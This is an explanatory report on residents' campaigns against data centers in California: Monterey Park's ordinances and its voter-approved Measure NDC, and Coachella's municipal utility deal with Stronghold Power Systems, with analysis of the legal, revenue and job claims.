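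More than 200 people attended the seven-hour hearing. Most opposed the data center and held up "No Data Center" placards as Marsh walked to the podium. He told them that HMC StratCap had invested tens of millions of dollars and become the city's largest landowner after years of negotiations, clearances and hearings. He said city officials had welcomed the project and the jobs and tax revenue it would bring. According to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers as it braces for possible lawsuit*, he also said the city had assured the company before it bought the site that a data center there would be viable.

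Then he said that there had been "no widespread opposition" until late the previous year, and people shouted, "You're a liar!"

Marsh was telling the truth on this point. The organizers themselves say that almost nobody knew about the project before November 2025 and that a hearing on it had drawn no audience. The implication that their earlier silence had meant consent angered residents, many of whom had never heard of the plan. His point about assurances is harder to judge. The favorable study gave the company grounds for optimism, but the rules allowing the council to refuse a data center in Saturn Park were public before the purchase, and a buyer would normally have checked them.

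Marsh ended by asking the city to work with the company on "alternative land uses" and a solution for Saturn Park that both sides could accept. He said that a special election in June would severely damage their ability to work together and that the company had to protect its legal rights.

Apart from the company's own people, the project's supporters that night were mainly union representatives in orange work vests. They said the city had already agreed to the investment, which overstated what the council had done. They also said that people who use online services should accept the buildings that run them. One member of the sheet metal workers' union, who promised to fight for other members' jobs, said, "Everybody loves the juice, but they don't like how it's squeezed." This charge of hypocrisy against opponents has some force, because the servers have to go somewhere, but that doesn't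 mean they belong 65 feet from apartments. Vernon, in the same county, had welcomed data centers.

Opponents who spoke at the hearings worried about property values, but also about AI taking jobs and threatening democracy. One called the project a "class injustice," and another wanted a town where people did not rely on "a robot or a program or an app to run their lives." HMC StratCap could have offered quieter chillers or cleaner generators to neighbors who feared noise and exhaust, but it had nothing comparable to offer people who objected to AI itself.

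Berger told the council that the developer had no vested right to finish the project under the old rules. In California, a developer usually gains that right only after receiving a building permit and doing substantial work in reliance on it. HMC StratCap had an application on file but no hearing date.

The council had only until March 6 to put a question on the June 2 ballot. Before voting, members had staff remove language that would have let developers build data centers on less than an acre. Ngo, Wong, Sanchez, Lo and Yang then voted to put the ban on the ballot. They also extended the moratorium to January 21, 2027, and asked staff to prepare an ordinance that could ban data centers before the election. Berger had recommended these overlapping measures to protect the city in court.

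The council set aside $210,000 for the special election and another $100,000 for litigation, according to City Council Transcripts' *Monterey Park, California*. It also authorized Berger to take whatever legal action he needed to defend its decisions, the city announced the next day in *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot* (2026).

### The withdrawal

On March 31, less than four weeks after Marsh's speech, HMC StratCap notified the city that it was withdrawing its application. It also said it would not contest the ballot measure, according to LAist's *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash*.

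The letter came from the developer's parent company, which LAist identified as DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, a real estate investment trust. The company gave the city's new restrictions and the coming vote as its reasons, writing, "These regulations are not conducive for data center development." It said HMC wanted to work with the city on productive uses for the Saturn Street property that the broader community would support, much as Marsh had proposed on March 4. The company did not concede that the data center would have harmed anyone, and its representatives did not answer LAist's requests for comment.

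The stated reasons are plausible. Under the extended moratorium, the city could not process the application before late January 2027, and by then voters might have banned the project outright. To fight the measure, the company would have had to pay for a campaign in a city where hundreds of people had turned out against it. A lawsuit would have been slow, and winning on the bias claim would probably have gotten the company only another hearing. The company could still use or sell the land.

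Roxana Farahani, a co-founder of No Data Center Monterey Park, credited the withdrawal to the neighbors' organizing, according to *Data Center Developer Withdraws Monterey Park Proposal* (2026), a report by the Colorado Boulevard news desk. The company's letter indirectly supports her view, because in it the company blamed restrictions that the council had adopted under pressure from residents. Organizers recognized that the withdrawal did not stop other developers, or HMC StratCap itself, from applying once the moratorium ended. Je-Show Yang, who managed the campaign for the ballot measure, urged residents to vote in June and the council to pass its own ban in the meantime. Some of the organizers had already joined a campaign in the nearby City of Industry, where they suspected that a proposed battery storage project would lead to another data center.

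## Monterey Park's ban and the vote on Measure NDC

HMC StratCap withdrew its application on March 31, leaving Monterey Park with no data center proposal. The city already had a moratorium running until January 2027, but the residents who had fought the project still wanted a permanent ban. The city council passed one in April, and voters approved another in June.

### Why the city used two instruments

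The council can rewrite the zoning code by itself, but only voters can amend the land-use element, the part of the general plan that guides what kind of development goes where. Voters approved the current element as Measure JJ in November 2020. City attorney Karl Berger called it the city's "land-use constitution," CALÓ News (2026) reported. The requirement for voter approval is older than Measure JJ. The City of Monterey Park's *City Attorney's Impartial Analysis Measure II* described it at a time when the last vote on the element had been in 2001.

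The council can quickly pass a ban in the zoning code, but three of its five members can repeal it. A ban in the land-use element needed voters' approval in the June election and might have lost, but once it passed, no council could remove it. Berger wanted both bans and told the council that he liked a "belt, suspenders and girdle approach," according to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*.

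Douglas Carstens, an environmental lawyer, wrote to the city on March 5 suggesting changes. In *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition*, Berger (2026) replied the next day that the council could not reconsider the ballot measure's wording because the filing deadline was that day. He invited Carstens to comment in April on the zoning changes, which the council could still edit.

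### The three ordinances of April 20

The council took up those changes at a special meeting on April 20. About 25 people had signed up to speak, and the meeting ended at 9:02 p.m., early compared with the winter hearings. Timothy Hou, the community development director, presented three nearly identical ordinances that differed mainly in when they would take effect, according to the machine-made transcript in Monterey Park City Council's *MPK City Council Meeting* (2026).

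The first was an urgency ordinance, which banned data centers as soon as the council adopted it. The second was a regular ordinance with the same ban. In California a regular ordinance needs a second vote and usually takes effect 30 days after that, but nobody can challenge it for lack of an emergency. The urgency ordinance was vulnerable to that challenge because the only known applicant had withdrawn three weeks earlier. The third ordinance would take effect on the same day as Measure NDC if voters passed the measure, which spared the city another round of notices and hearings to match its zoning to the amended general plan.

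The motion passed, and on May 6 the council approved the prohibition on its consent calendar, which groups routine items for a single vote, according to Monterey Park City Council's *City Council Meeting* (2026). Thirty days from then was June 5, three days after the election, so in the weeks before the election the city was relying on the urgency ordinance and the old moratorium.

The City of Monterey Park's *Notice of Exemption* (2026) also declares the ban exempt from CEQA, on the grounds that it would cause no physical change. The city filed the notice on May 8, and filing one generally shortens the time to bring a CEQA lawsuit to 35 days.

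All three ordinances were retroactive to June 21, 2023. Hou did not explain the date, but the likely aim was to cover the whole period, starting with the Marketplace Specific Plan of 2023, in which the city's rules had encouraged data centers. HMC StratCap's site plan and its purchase of the land came later. Retroactivity could not have taken away a vested right to build, but Berger had already said that the company did not appear to have one.

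The ordinances also declared data centers a public nuisance, a legal category for things that harm a whole community. A city can ask a court to shut down a nuisance, and it generally does not have to prove harm in the particular case if an ordinance already classifies the use as a nuisance. The classification may also help the city defend against an owner's claim for compensation, because owners have no right to maintain a nuisance. But courts do not have to accept the city's classification.

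Hrag Balian, a founder of the residents' campaign, defended the label by comparing large data centers to a car that can't go slower than 80 miles an hour in a city with a limit of 40. He told the council that these data centers have "no slow mode." That may be true of the biggest ones, but the ban also covers small ones, like the data center that a bank once ran on Saturn Street.

Another speaker said a University of Cambridge study of satellite data had found that surface temperatures around data centers rose by an average of 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit, with effects up to 6.2 miles away. Surface temperature, meaning the temperature of roofs and ground, can rise wherever a large building replaces vegetation. Saturn Street already had a large building, so the finding would be a poor guide to the effect of a new one there.

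### Server rooms and a leftover entry

The ordinances allow an "associated data room or server room," an enclosed space whose equipment serves only the main use of the same site, because a ban on all server rooms would have affected hospitals, schools and offices. A clinic can store its own patient records, but it cannot rent out space for other companies' servers. If the bank on Saturn Street used its computers to serve branches elsewhere, the exception might not have covered it.

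The other gap involved "data processing facility," an older term under which a project could get a ministerial permit. The draft ordinances deleted both that term and "data center" from the Saturn Park rules. But a resident named Carrie noticed that a table for another business zone still listed a data processing facility as a permitted use, which would have let a developer apply under that name.

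Hou told the council that the new ban made the entry moot, and staff recommended deleting it anyway. Deletion was safer because a developer's lawyer could cite a contradiction in the zoning code. Mayor Elizabeth Yang praised staff for fixing the problem within hours of the first emails about it. Carrie said she had raised it at the previous meeting and in about three emails to the city manager since then.

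### The unions' case for reviewing each project

Most of the opposition on April 20 came from members of the Laborers' International Union of North America, who objected to a ban on projects that nobody had proposed yet. Ralph Velador, speaking for the union's regional council, described the steps a project already had to pass, including environmental review, and pointed out that the city could stop it at any step. "Not every data center is a behemoth," he said. Other members spoke about apprenticeships for veterans and for young people who do not go to college.

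Velador was right that the council did not need a ban to refuse a data center in Saturn Park, because it could already reject the development agreement that each one required. A ban prevents the city from approving a small or unusually clean project, but it has the advantage of taking the decision away from future councils.

Residents wanted exactly that. Dave Jones, who lives in the city's fifth district, reminded the audience that the whole council had voted for data centers before it voted against them, and said it could "just as easily vote for them again in the future." This is a good argument for the ballot measure but not for the ordinances, which a later council could repeal. It also answers Velador better than any claim about noise or water does, because case-by-case review depends on the judgment of the people doing it.

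Some of the sharpest replies came from union members who lived in the city. Vicente Ocampo said that bomb makers have jobs too, but are not there when the bomb goes off. He asked the laborers to build a Trader Joe's instead. Steven Kung, who belongs to the directors' and writers' guilds, accused the building trades of acting as a lobby for technology companies.

Jason Baez of the Laborers challenged the opponents' claim to speak for Monterey Park. He said that about 100 of them had come, or 0.17% of a city of 60,000, and that everyone else had stayed home because they "don't have a problem with this." Attendance at a Monday night meeting is a poor measure of opinion in either direction, and the election six weeks later was a much better one.

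### What Measure NDC says

Measure NDC adds a prohibition to the land-use element: "All data centers are prohibited throughout the City." It defines a data center as a building, a group of structures or a dedicated space within a building that houses a large group of networked computers for the remote storage, processing or distribution of large amounts of data. The ban lasts until voters end it. According to the City of Monterey Park's *A Resolution Calling a Special Election on June 2, 2026* (2026), the measure needed a simple majority and would take effect 10 days after the council certified the result.

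An earlier draft of the measure covered only data centers on an acre or more. It also exempted data processing facilities on less than an acre that were incidental to another use. On March 4, the council had staff strike the acreage limit, and the exemption for incidental facilities was dropped too. Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure NDC, Prohibit Data Centers Measure (June 2026)* still quoted the earlier draft when it listed the measure before the election.

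The council's ordinances exempt server rooms, but Measure NDC does not. The words "large" and "remote" in the measure probably exclude ordinary server rooms. However, the measure requires courts to interpret it broadly, and where zoning conflicts with the general plan, the plan prevails. No one is likely to sue over the servers that hold a hospital's records. A company that keeps a big room of servers for customers in other cities is at greater risk, and if a court ruled against it, only another election could change the rule.

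The text of Measure NDC shows signs of haste. One clause directs the council to repair any part that a court strikes down so as "to allow imposition of the tax," but the measure has no tax. The phrase presumably came from another measure and should do no harm.

### The campaign

All five council members signed the ballot argument in favor of Measure NDC. The argument, *Vote Yes on Measure* (Yang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), warned of diesel exhaust, constant noise from cooling systems, a strained power grid and few jobs. Its first point was that data centers can use millions of gallons of water to cool their computers. Some do, but the Saturn Street data center, the only one most voters had heard of, was designed with closed-loop cooling, so water use was one of the weaker objections to it. The council's strongest argument was that a city can hardly get rid of a data center once it has allowed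 one.

The wording of the ballot question also favored the ban. The question was whether to ban data centers "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health" and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates, with no mention of costs such as lost tax revenue. State law calls for impartial wording in local ballot questions, and an opponent with money might have challenged this one in court.

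No such opponent appeared, and HMC StratCap had promised not to contest the measure. Kung told the April 20 meeting that Yang and Henry Lo, the mayor pro tem, had each given $1,000 to the Yes on NDC campaign. Much of the campaign's work was door-knocking by volunteers. They found that the wording confused people, because a voter who wanted no data centers had to vote yes. One resident spent part of that week replacing "No Data Center" yard signs with "Yes on NDC" ones.

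### The result

The measure led the first counts by 6,316 votes to 1,006, with 86.3% in favor, according to *One Big Loser in the California Primary is Already Clear*. Many articles reported only those early figures. By June 10 the count was 10,321 to 1,362, with 88.3% in favor, according to Betz (2026) in *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. About 92% of the ballots counted between those two tallies were in favor. The county had not yet certified the election on June 10, so the final figures may differ slightly, but no plausible number of remaining ballots could have changed the outcome.

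Ballot Book's *City of Monterey Park* lists 32,715 voters in the city, which puts turnout on the measure at about 36% as of the June 10 count. Turnout across Los Angeles County was 37.8%, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Election Results Certified by LA County Board of Supervisors* (2026), so turnout in the special election was roughly ordinary for a primary. About 32% of all registered voters in the city voted yes. That was about a hundred times as many people as Baez had counted in the room, though he could still say that most of the city had not spoken.

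### Was it the first ban in the country?

Neighboring Alhambra, also in the San Gabriel Valley, banned data centers before Monterey Park did, when its council updated the zoning code, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026) was therefore wrong to call Monterey Park the first city in the nation to officially ban them. Alhambra's ban also conflicts with the claim by Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, that Monterey Park's would be the first in California, and with KVCR's later description of Coachella as the second California city to adopt one.

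The best-supported claim is that Monterey Park was the first to ban data centers by a public vote, as GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation's First to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reports. Before the election, Ballotpedia listed four other local measures on data centers for 2026, and none was a citywide ban. Voters in Augusta Township, Michigan, were to vote on rezoning land for one project. Measures in Janesville and Port Washington, Wisconsin, would require voter approval for certain large developments or tax districts, and one in Boulder City, Nevada, would allow data centers in a particular valley. The list does not rule out a little-known vote in an earlier year.

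### HMC StratCap and the empty site

HMC StratCap did not respond to ABC7 Los Angeles' request for comment on the result (*Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC, banning power-hungry data centers*, 2026). There is no public sign that it carried out its threat to sue. California generally allows 90 days to challenge a zoning ordinance, so the deadline for the one the council approved on May 6 passed in early August. The company could still seek damages through federal constitutional claims, which have a two-year deadline, but the conciliatory tone of its withdrawal letter makes that unlikely.

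The replacement for the data center plan is unsettled. In April, Jones publicly offered to help the company find another use for the land, adding that it was "nobody's favorite company in this city." Lo wanted residents, the city and the unions to discuss Saturn Park after the election. Residents suggested shops and parks, which would appeal to neighbors more than a data center with 23 rooftop chillers but may earn the owner much less on land that cost it $39 million.

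Many speakers on April 20 had already moved on to battery storage. Citing the risk of fire, they asked for a ban on standalone battery energy storage systems, which are large banks of batteries that store electricity for the grid. The council told staff to research the subject. Vinh Ngo cautioned that state law overrides cities on some aspects of battery storage, and Thomas Wong, who works on climate policy, said the region needs storage.

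### Alhambra and South El Monte

Alhambra followed Monterey Park in adopting a council ban on data centers before holding a vote. In July, its council added the question to the November ballot (Gile, 2026, *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*). The Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Measures Appearing on the Ballot* (2026) lists it as Measure DB, which asked voters to affirm the council's ban.

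National tallies indicate that Measure NDC passed. Restrictions on data centers won in 40 of 41 local measures that month (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026). The only place that voted against them was a town in North Dakota (Inland News Today, *Data centers were on the ballot across the nation. They got crushed*, 2026).

No data center was planned in South El Monte, a few miles to the east, when its council unanimously adopted two 45-day moratoriums on October 6, one on data centers and one on battery storage. The council planned to consider permanent bans later. Residents were worried about land where the developer Magellan Value Partners had wanted to build a warehouse. The city had recently rejected the warehouse, but the company still owned the site, according to *South El Monte Puts 45 Day Moratorium on Data Center* (Greenspon, 2026).

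Cherie Cabral, who spoke for two construction industry groups, told the council that the moratorium was illegal. She said the state statute requires a current and immediate threat, and a hum that neighbors might hear does not qualify. She had a strong case on data centers, because Huntington Park's charter school freeze had failed in court even though applicants were making inquiries, and South El Monte had no data center in development. The battery moratorium was slightly easier to defend, because a battery fire in nearby La Verne had forced evacuations in September, but a fire in another city does not prove that South El Monte was about to approve something dangerous. A 45-day moratorium can expire before a court rules on it, and this one would have lapsed on November 20 without an extension.

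The union members who spoke there agreed that they needed work, but on little else. Frankie Jimenez, an ironworker, accepted that data centers might need more safeguards and wanted the city to write them through its normal planning process. Baez, who had also spoken in Monterey Park, said people can find a danger in almost anything and gestured at the council's water bottles. Cesar Lamas, who like Baez had been at the April hearing, did not address safety. "I got to put food on the table somehow," he said. Araceli Del Campo Lopez, a former crane operator who had been out of work for six years, opposed the projects because of climate change.

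### The places a city ban does not reach

Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park had adopted temporary moratoriums by the time Monterey Park voted, the Los Angeles Times reported. Each council has to decide whether to write permanent rules before its moratorium expires.

A city's ban also applies only within its limits. South San Gabriel, next to Monterey Park, is not part of any city, so Los Angeles County's Board of Supervisors controls its land use. Kung told the Monterey Park council that opponents had attended a supervisors' meeting and left angry at what he called "shameful actions." He said the same of the City of Industry's council.

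The campaign faces a harder fight in the City of Industry. Kung told ABC7 that the city was "paving the way" for a data center and building battery storage to power it, and that his group meant to stop the project. Samuel Brown, of a coalition that grew out of the Monterey Park campaign, said that city officials had removed him from meetings and often cut public comment to one minute. LAist's *San Gabriel Valley residents fighting data centers hit a 12-mile-long snag* (2026) describes the city as an economic powerhouse that seems unaccountable to the residents around it. It consists almost entirely of warehouses, factories and shops, and had fewer than 300 residents in the 2020 census. Opponents in Monterey Park won by turning out more than 10,000 voters, but most of the people living near a data center in the City of Industry would be residents of other cities, who cannot vote there.

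## Coachella's technology campus and its agreement to create a city utility

Coachella wanted to create its own electric utility, whereas the developer in Monterey Park wanted to connect one building to an existing one. The city chose Stronghold Power Systems as its partner, and Stronghold's data centers would be the utility's first customers and pay for it. The city signed a contract with Stronghold in February 2026. The council voted to end the contract in June and passed a permanent ban on data centers, with some exemptions, in August, according to *Coachella City Council passes permanent ban on data centers* (Reyes, 2026).

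### The size of the campus

Stronghold planned its Coachella Valley Technology Campus for the city's eastern edge, near Avenue 52 and Fillmore Street. The site is across from mobile home parks and about two miles from an elementary school, the Palm Springs Tribune reported.

Published figures for the campus's size differ mainly because some cover only the first stage. The City of Coachella's draft *Municipal Utility Development Agreement* (2026), which staff put before the council, describes a first stage of 240 acres inside the city, with six data center buildings and at least 270 MW of electrical capacity. A second stage would add about 300 MW on 210 acres of neighboring county land, which the city would first have to annex. Together the two stages come to 450 acres and about 570 MW. The industry directory Data Center Map lists more than 600 MW in its entry *Coachella Valley Technology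 Campus*.

Accounts also disagree about the number of buildings in the first stage. In May the developers proposed six buildings on the 240 acres, with a total of roughly 3 million square feet, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella Residents Pack Town Hall Over Proposed AI Data Center* (2026). A Business Insider article, reposted as Business News Orange County's *The city of Coachella considers a data center moratorium after big-time backlash* (2026), puts three buildings in the first stage, each with about a million square feet and 90 MW, and six on the full 450 acres. Both accounts put the first stage at about 3 million square feet and 270 MW. That stage alone would have needed more than five times the power of the Saturn Street data center.

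Stronghold told the council in February that it expected to finish the environmental review by the end of 2026, start building in 2027 and complete the first stage by 2029, The Riverside Record reported. Its chief executive, Scott Bailey, said the company had "notable partners" lined up. The contract still required the company to obtain firm commitments from tenants.

### Why Coachella wanted its own utility

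The Imperial Irrigation District (IID), the public water and power utility of the Imperial Valley to the south, has supplied electricity to the Coachella Valley since 1943. Its 100-year agreement to do so is nearing its end, according to KVCR News' *Coachella residents call for data center moratorium as debate expands*.

The city had tried for more than a decade to get power lines and substations built on the undeveloped land on its east side. In the report *Discussion on Municipal Utility Development Agreement with Stronghold Power Systems, Inc* (Gonzalez and Guiboa, 2026), city officials blamed IID, saying it was unwilling to invest there. But a utility has good reason to be cautious about such land, because if it builds a substation for a development that never comes, its existing customers bear the cost.

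In July 2019 the council created a utility on paper to serve the area, and IID formally objected six months later. A consultant's 2024 study found that the utility would be feasible when the area grew (Pattison, Baron and Price, 2026, *Approve Municipal Utility Development Agreement with Coachella Valley Power Services, LLC*). But developers were unlikely to build without power, and lenders were unlikely to finance a substation that had no customers.

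The city looked for a private company to pay for the system, and three submitted proposals. It selected Stronghold in May 2025. According to Gonzalez and Guiboa, the city chose Stronghold because the company knew the city's needs, would fund the infrastructure at its own risk, had an affiliate that owned land the electrical system needed, and was already planning a development that would provide customers.

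This solved the shortage of customers but created a conflict of interest. Stronghold would recommend the utility's electricity rates while recruiting the data centers that paid them. Low rates would help it attract tenants, but high rates would increase its fee. The council kept the final say over rates, but it would have relied on Stronghold for the forecasts and financial models behind them.

### What each side promised

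The contract was with a Stronghold subsidiary, Coachella Valley Power Services. The subsidiary would design the electrical system, prepare the environmental studies, pay for construction, buy the electricity and run the utility for 20 years. The two sides could agree to extend this by up to ten years. The city would oversee the work, set the rates and send the bills, and at the end it would own all the equipment at no charge.

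The new utility would have depended on IID's transmission lines. Pattison and colleagues expected batteries and fuel cells on the campus to meet about 20% of the demand. The other 80%, or about 216 of the 270 MW, would have come from power plants elsewhere in the region. Federal rules require IID to carry other utilities' power on nondiscriminatory terms, and the city had applied for this service. The draft allows for delays in arranging a gas supply, which suggests the fuel cells would have run on natural gas.

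The draft could have made the city's relationship with IID more difficult. It authorized Stronghold and the city manager to negotiate with IID to acquire its facilities in and around the campus. It also gave Stronghold the first right to serve other parts of the undeveloped east side if the city utility expanded.

The city promised its "best efforts" to speed up planning and permits. It would waive its planning and building fees as far as the law allowed and provide free access to public rights-of-way. It would also pay for its own staff, lawyers and consultants, at an estimated cost of $500,000.

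The city also made two promises that became awkward once residents objected. It agreed to cooperate reasonably with Stronghold in reducing the effects of "local resistance" on the project, and not to adopt any ordinance that would expand the company's obligations or limit its compensation under the contract. A ban on data centers removes the customers whose bills would have paid the company, although it does not directly expand Stronghold's obligations or limit its compensation.

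### How the data centers would have paid for the utility

The utility would have put its customers' payments into a restricted account and spent them in a fixed order:

1. The companies that sold it electricity.
2. Its other operating expenses.
3. A share for the utility itself, equal to 8% of gross revenue.
4. Reserves for operating costs and unpaid bills.
5. Stronghold's fee, which was everything left over.

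Stronghold had to repay its lenders from that fee, so it would have been the first to lose money if the campus used less power than expected. Staff told the council that the company was responsible for any shortfall.

This protection was weaker than it sounds because the subsidiary made the promise, and its main income would have been the same leftover fee. If the data centers closed, the fee would disappear just when the city needed the subsidiary to cover the losses. The draft required performance bonds during construction but no general guarantee from the parent company. It also called for the two sides to discuss raising rates if revenue fell short, but that would not help much if the main customers had left.

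The new utility was to serve only the campus area at first. Existing households would have stayed with IID, so the campus could have affected their bills only through IID's rates.

### The terms for ending the deal

Leaving the contract would have cost little before construction began but a lot afterward. The first 12 months were a development period, which Stronghold could extend by 180 days. During that time, Stronghold had to arrange financing, tenants and a grid connection, and the city had to complete the environmental review. If both sides were satisfied, the city would issue a notice to proceed and construction could begin.

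During this period, Stronghold could leave the agreement on 30 days' notice if it judged the project unfeasible, but the city could not leave without cause. Lincoln Bogard, the interim city manager, and Ryan Guiboa, the city attorney, advised the council on this problem in *Consideration and Possible Action Regarding Municipal Utility Development Agreement* (2026), written for its June 4 meeting. They argued that the city could ultimately refuse to proceed even if Stronghold met every condition, so the only open question was when the city could terminate the agreement. They added that the city would not be acting in good faith if it let the company keep spending money on a campus the city was unlikely to accept.

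The draft only partly supports them. Under it, the city "will" issue the notice once the conditions are met, which sounds like an obligation. But one condition was the council's approval after the environmental review, and the council was free to withhold it. The city's right to refuse would therefore have been strong at the end of the review, but it was less certain in June, before Stronghold had submitted any studies.

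The company was not clearly behind schedule. By June 4 it had begun applying for a connection to IID's grid but had not delivered the engineering design or the environmental documents, which Bogard and Guiboa said were due by August 11. Under the draft, such dates are goals, and delays are not grounds for termination if a party is working diligently and in good faith.

Stronghold had little chance of recovering its early costs under the contract. The draft twice provides that the city does not have to reimburse them, but one of those passages is badly edited. It begins with an unfinished sentence about the city deciding not to proceed and ends by requiring "payment" within 30 days after the company documents its costs. A lawyer for Stronghold could argue that the city owed something if it decided not to proceed, but the other passage, which uses the phrase "in no event," rules out reimbursement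 much more clearly. Disputes would go to binding arbitration, and neither side could claim consequential damages (indirect losses).

The city could not have ended the contract early until the utility had operated for ten years, and it would still have needed to agree on terms with Stronghold. The city would have had to pay off the company's loans and compensate Stronghold for the profit it expected to make in the remaining years of the contract.

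### What the city never approved

The council approved the utility contract but never approved the data centers. Stronghold applied for the campus early in 2026, and the city rejected the application as incomplete, partly because it contained no environmental documents. The company had not resubmitted it by June 4, according to a separate staff report, Bogard and Guiboa (2026), *Urgency Ordinance Establishing a Temporary (45-Day) Moratorium on Data Center Development*. The site also needed rezoning. Residents and council members therefore argued about water, noise and air pollution without a site-specific study of any of these issues.

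City officials said publicly that they had not approved the campus and that it would need an environmental impact report. This was accurate, but the city had also signed a contract that depended on the campus. Staff had recommended signing it without a CEQA review, arguing that the contract did not commit the city to build anything and that the design was still too vague to study.

That position was defensible but open to challenge. California courts look at whether a city has in practice committed itself to a project before reviewing it, and a clause preserving the city's discretion does not always settle the question. Coachella's draft expressly allowed the council to require changes or reject the project after the review. But it already specified the site, the number of buildings and the minimum amount of power, and the city had promised to help advance the project.

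The contract did not require the utility to serve data centers forever. Bogard and Guiboa advised that it could serve housing, shops or industry instead if both sides modified the agreement. Stephanie Ambriz, a resident, had told the council, "You can build a utility without data centers." But no other development in the contract was ready to use 270 MW, and ordinary growth would have supported only a much smaller system.

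### The supporters' case

Bailey told the council that the campus could generate more than $20 million a year for the city. The developers also promised hundreds of local jobs. At a town hall in May, the company's panelists stressed that Coachella needed reliable electricity to attract investment and provide services as it grew, according to The Palm Springs Post's *Valley residents confront officials at data center town hall over unanswered questions*.

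The most prominent outside supporter was Toper Taylor, the mayor of Indian Wells, a wealthy city in the same valley. In an op-ed for The Desert Sun, Taylor told Coachella to "wake up." He wrote that it had a weak tax base and no major retail or large employer, and that even the income from the Coachella music festival went to neighboring Indio. He argued that the campus would bring tens of millions of dollars, infrastructure and energy independence, and would use farmland that was already fallow. If Coachella refused, he wrote, the data centers and their jobs and taxes would go to another California city, or to Nevada or Arizona.

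Coachella Valley Independent's *A Note From the Editor* (2026) quotes much of the op-ed in order to attack it. The editor, Jimmy Boegle, objected to the mayor of an affluent, mostly white city lecturing a poorer city that is 97% Hispanic, and suggested that Indian Wells host its own data center. But Boegle agreed with Taylor that California needs data centers and that demand would move elsewhere. This is the strongest part of Taylor's case because it shows that Coachella would lose something by refusing, although the size of the loss depends on how much of the promised money and work would have reached the city.

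Taylor also called the campus Coachella's "Tesla moment," comparing it to Fremont, the Northern California city where Tesla makes cars. The comparison is poor because a large car factory employs thousands of people and a data center far fewer. Fremont was also a manufacturing city before Tesla arrived, since General Motors and Toyota had built cars at the plant Tesla took over.

Coachella's mayor, Frank Figueroa, answered Taylor in person at an Indian Wells council meeting on June 18, saying that Coachella's leaders understood their own community's needs. The op-ed was published before Coachella decided to end the contract, and three Coachella council members criticized it at the June 4 meeting where they voted to do so, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella City Council Halts Data Center Project, Cuts Ties with Stronghold Power*. NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella Mayor Frank Figueroa Confronts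 Indian Wells City Council* (2026) mistakenly describes the op-ed as a response to that decision.

### Water and the grid

Bailey said that the campus would use closed-loop cooling and would not use the city's drinking water. In KVCR News' *Coachella considers moratorium on data centers as community pushes back* (2026), he said the system would be filled with non-potable water from the canal. The draft contract is compatible with this, since it lists cooling water separately from the domestic supply. But canal water in the Coachella Valley comes from the Colorado River, and farms depend on it, so the amount the campus used would still matter. A closed loop would use little water once filled, but an environmental report would have had to check how much the whole campus needed in desert heat.

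Taylor dismissed the concern about water with "Give me a break" and pointed out that farming uses a lot of water too. This would be a good argument for replacing an irrigated field with a data center, but he also argued that the land was fallow, and a fallow field uses little or no irrigation water.

The promised grid investment was more solid. Stronghold would have paid for a substation connection and lines that the city would eventually own. But a city does not need its own utility to get private money for the grid. The Riverside County Board of Supervisors, for example, considered an agreement under which developers would help pay for more transformer capacity at Avenue 58. The county would reserve $7.9 million in redevelopment funds and another $250,000 in case developers failed to pay. In May, IID also proposed that customers requesting 20 MW or more, and running almost constantly, pay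 for the infrastructure and power they needed (Marra, 2026, *Eastern Coachella Valley Draws A Line In The Sand Against Data Centers*). If IID's fear of paying for unused equipment was the main obstacle on the east side, such arrangements could reduce that fear without a new utility.

### Would the city have received $20 million a year?

The developers usually cited $21 million a year, or about $500 for each of Coachella's roughly 42,000 residents. HMC StratCap had offered Monterey Park about $80 per resident.

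The 8% share of the utility's revenue could account for the whole $21 million promised. At full load the first stage would use 270,000 kW × 8,760 hours, or about 2.37 billion kilowatt-hours a year. For 8% of revenue to equal $21 million, the data centers would have to pay $262.5 million, or about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a believable price for a large customer in California, but the calculation assumes that tenants fill the campus and run it at full load all year. At 70% of full load and the same average price, the share would fall to $14.7 million. The city would have received no share until the utility began operating, around 2029.

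The city might not have been free to spend the money as it liked. Staff described the 8% as a revenue share for the city, but under the draft it would go to the utility. Staff also noted that the rates had to comply with Proposition 26, a state constitutional amendment that treats many government charges above the cost of a service as taxes requiring voter approval. Spending the money on parks or police could have brought a legal challenge, though using it to run the utility would have been fairly safe.

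Taxes could have added to the total. California's basic property tax is 1% of assessed value, so $1 billion of buildings and servers would yield $10 million a year. The city would have to share that with schools, the county and other agencies. The utility's own equipment would probably have yielded nothing, because property that a California city owns within its limits is generally exempt. Many states exempt servers from sales tax to attract data centers. California has offered no such general exemption, which makes Taylor's forecast of tens of millions of dollars more plausible than it would be in those states.

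### How many permanent jobs?

The Saturn Street project allows a rough check of the promise of hundreds of jobs. Its planners expected up to 26 workers in a 218,400-square-foot building with a maximum demand of 49.9 MW. Coachella's first stage would employ about 140 people at the same number of workers per megawatt, or about 360 at the same number per square foot. Hundreds of permanent jobs were therefore possible, though the higher estimate is probably too high because buildings on a large campus can share guards, technicians and managers.

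Even 360 jobs on a 240-acre site would be only 1.5 per acre. The draft contract required the prevailing wage for construction workers on the electrical system, but it did not set a minimum number of jobs or reserve any for Coachella residents. Construction would have employed more people for a few years, but many of them could have come from elsewhere in the region.

Even a few jobs can matter to a small city. Mark Morgan is the assistant city manager of Hermiston, Oregon, whose region has about 10 data centers. In & the West's *Thirsty for power and water, AI-crunching data centers sprout across the West*, he said that data centers with 200 jobs fit in "pretty nicely" because the community did not want to be overwhelmed with 10,000. He compared them favorably with the local potato-processing plants, where the work is dangerous and poorly paid. Coachella residents who work in the fields might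 make a similar comparison, but they would benefit only if the data centers hired and trained them.

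## How Coachella went from an agreement to a ban

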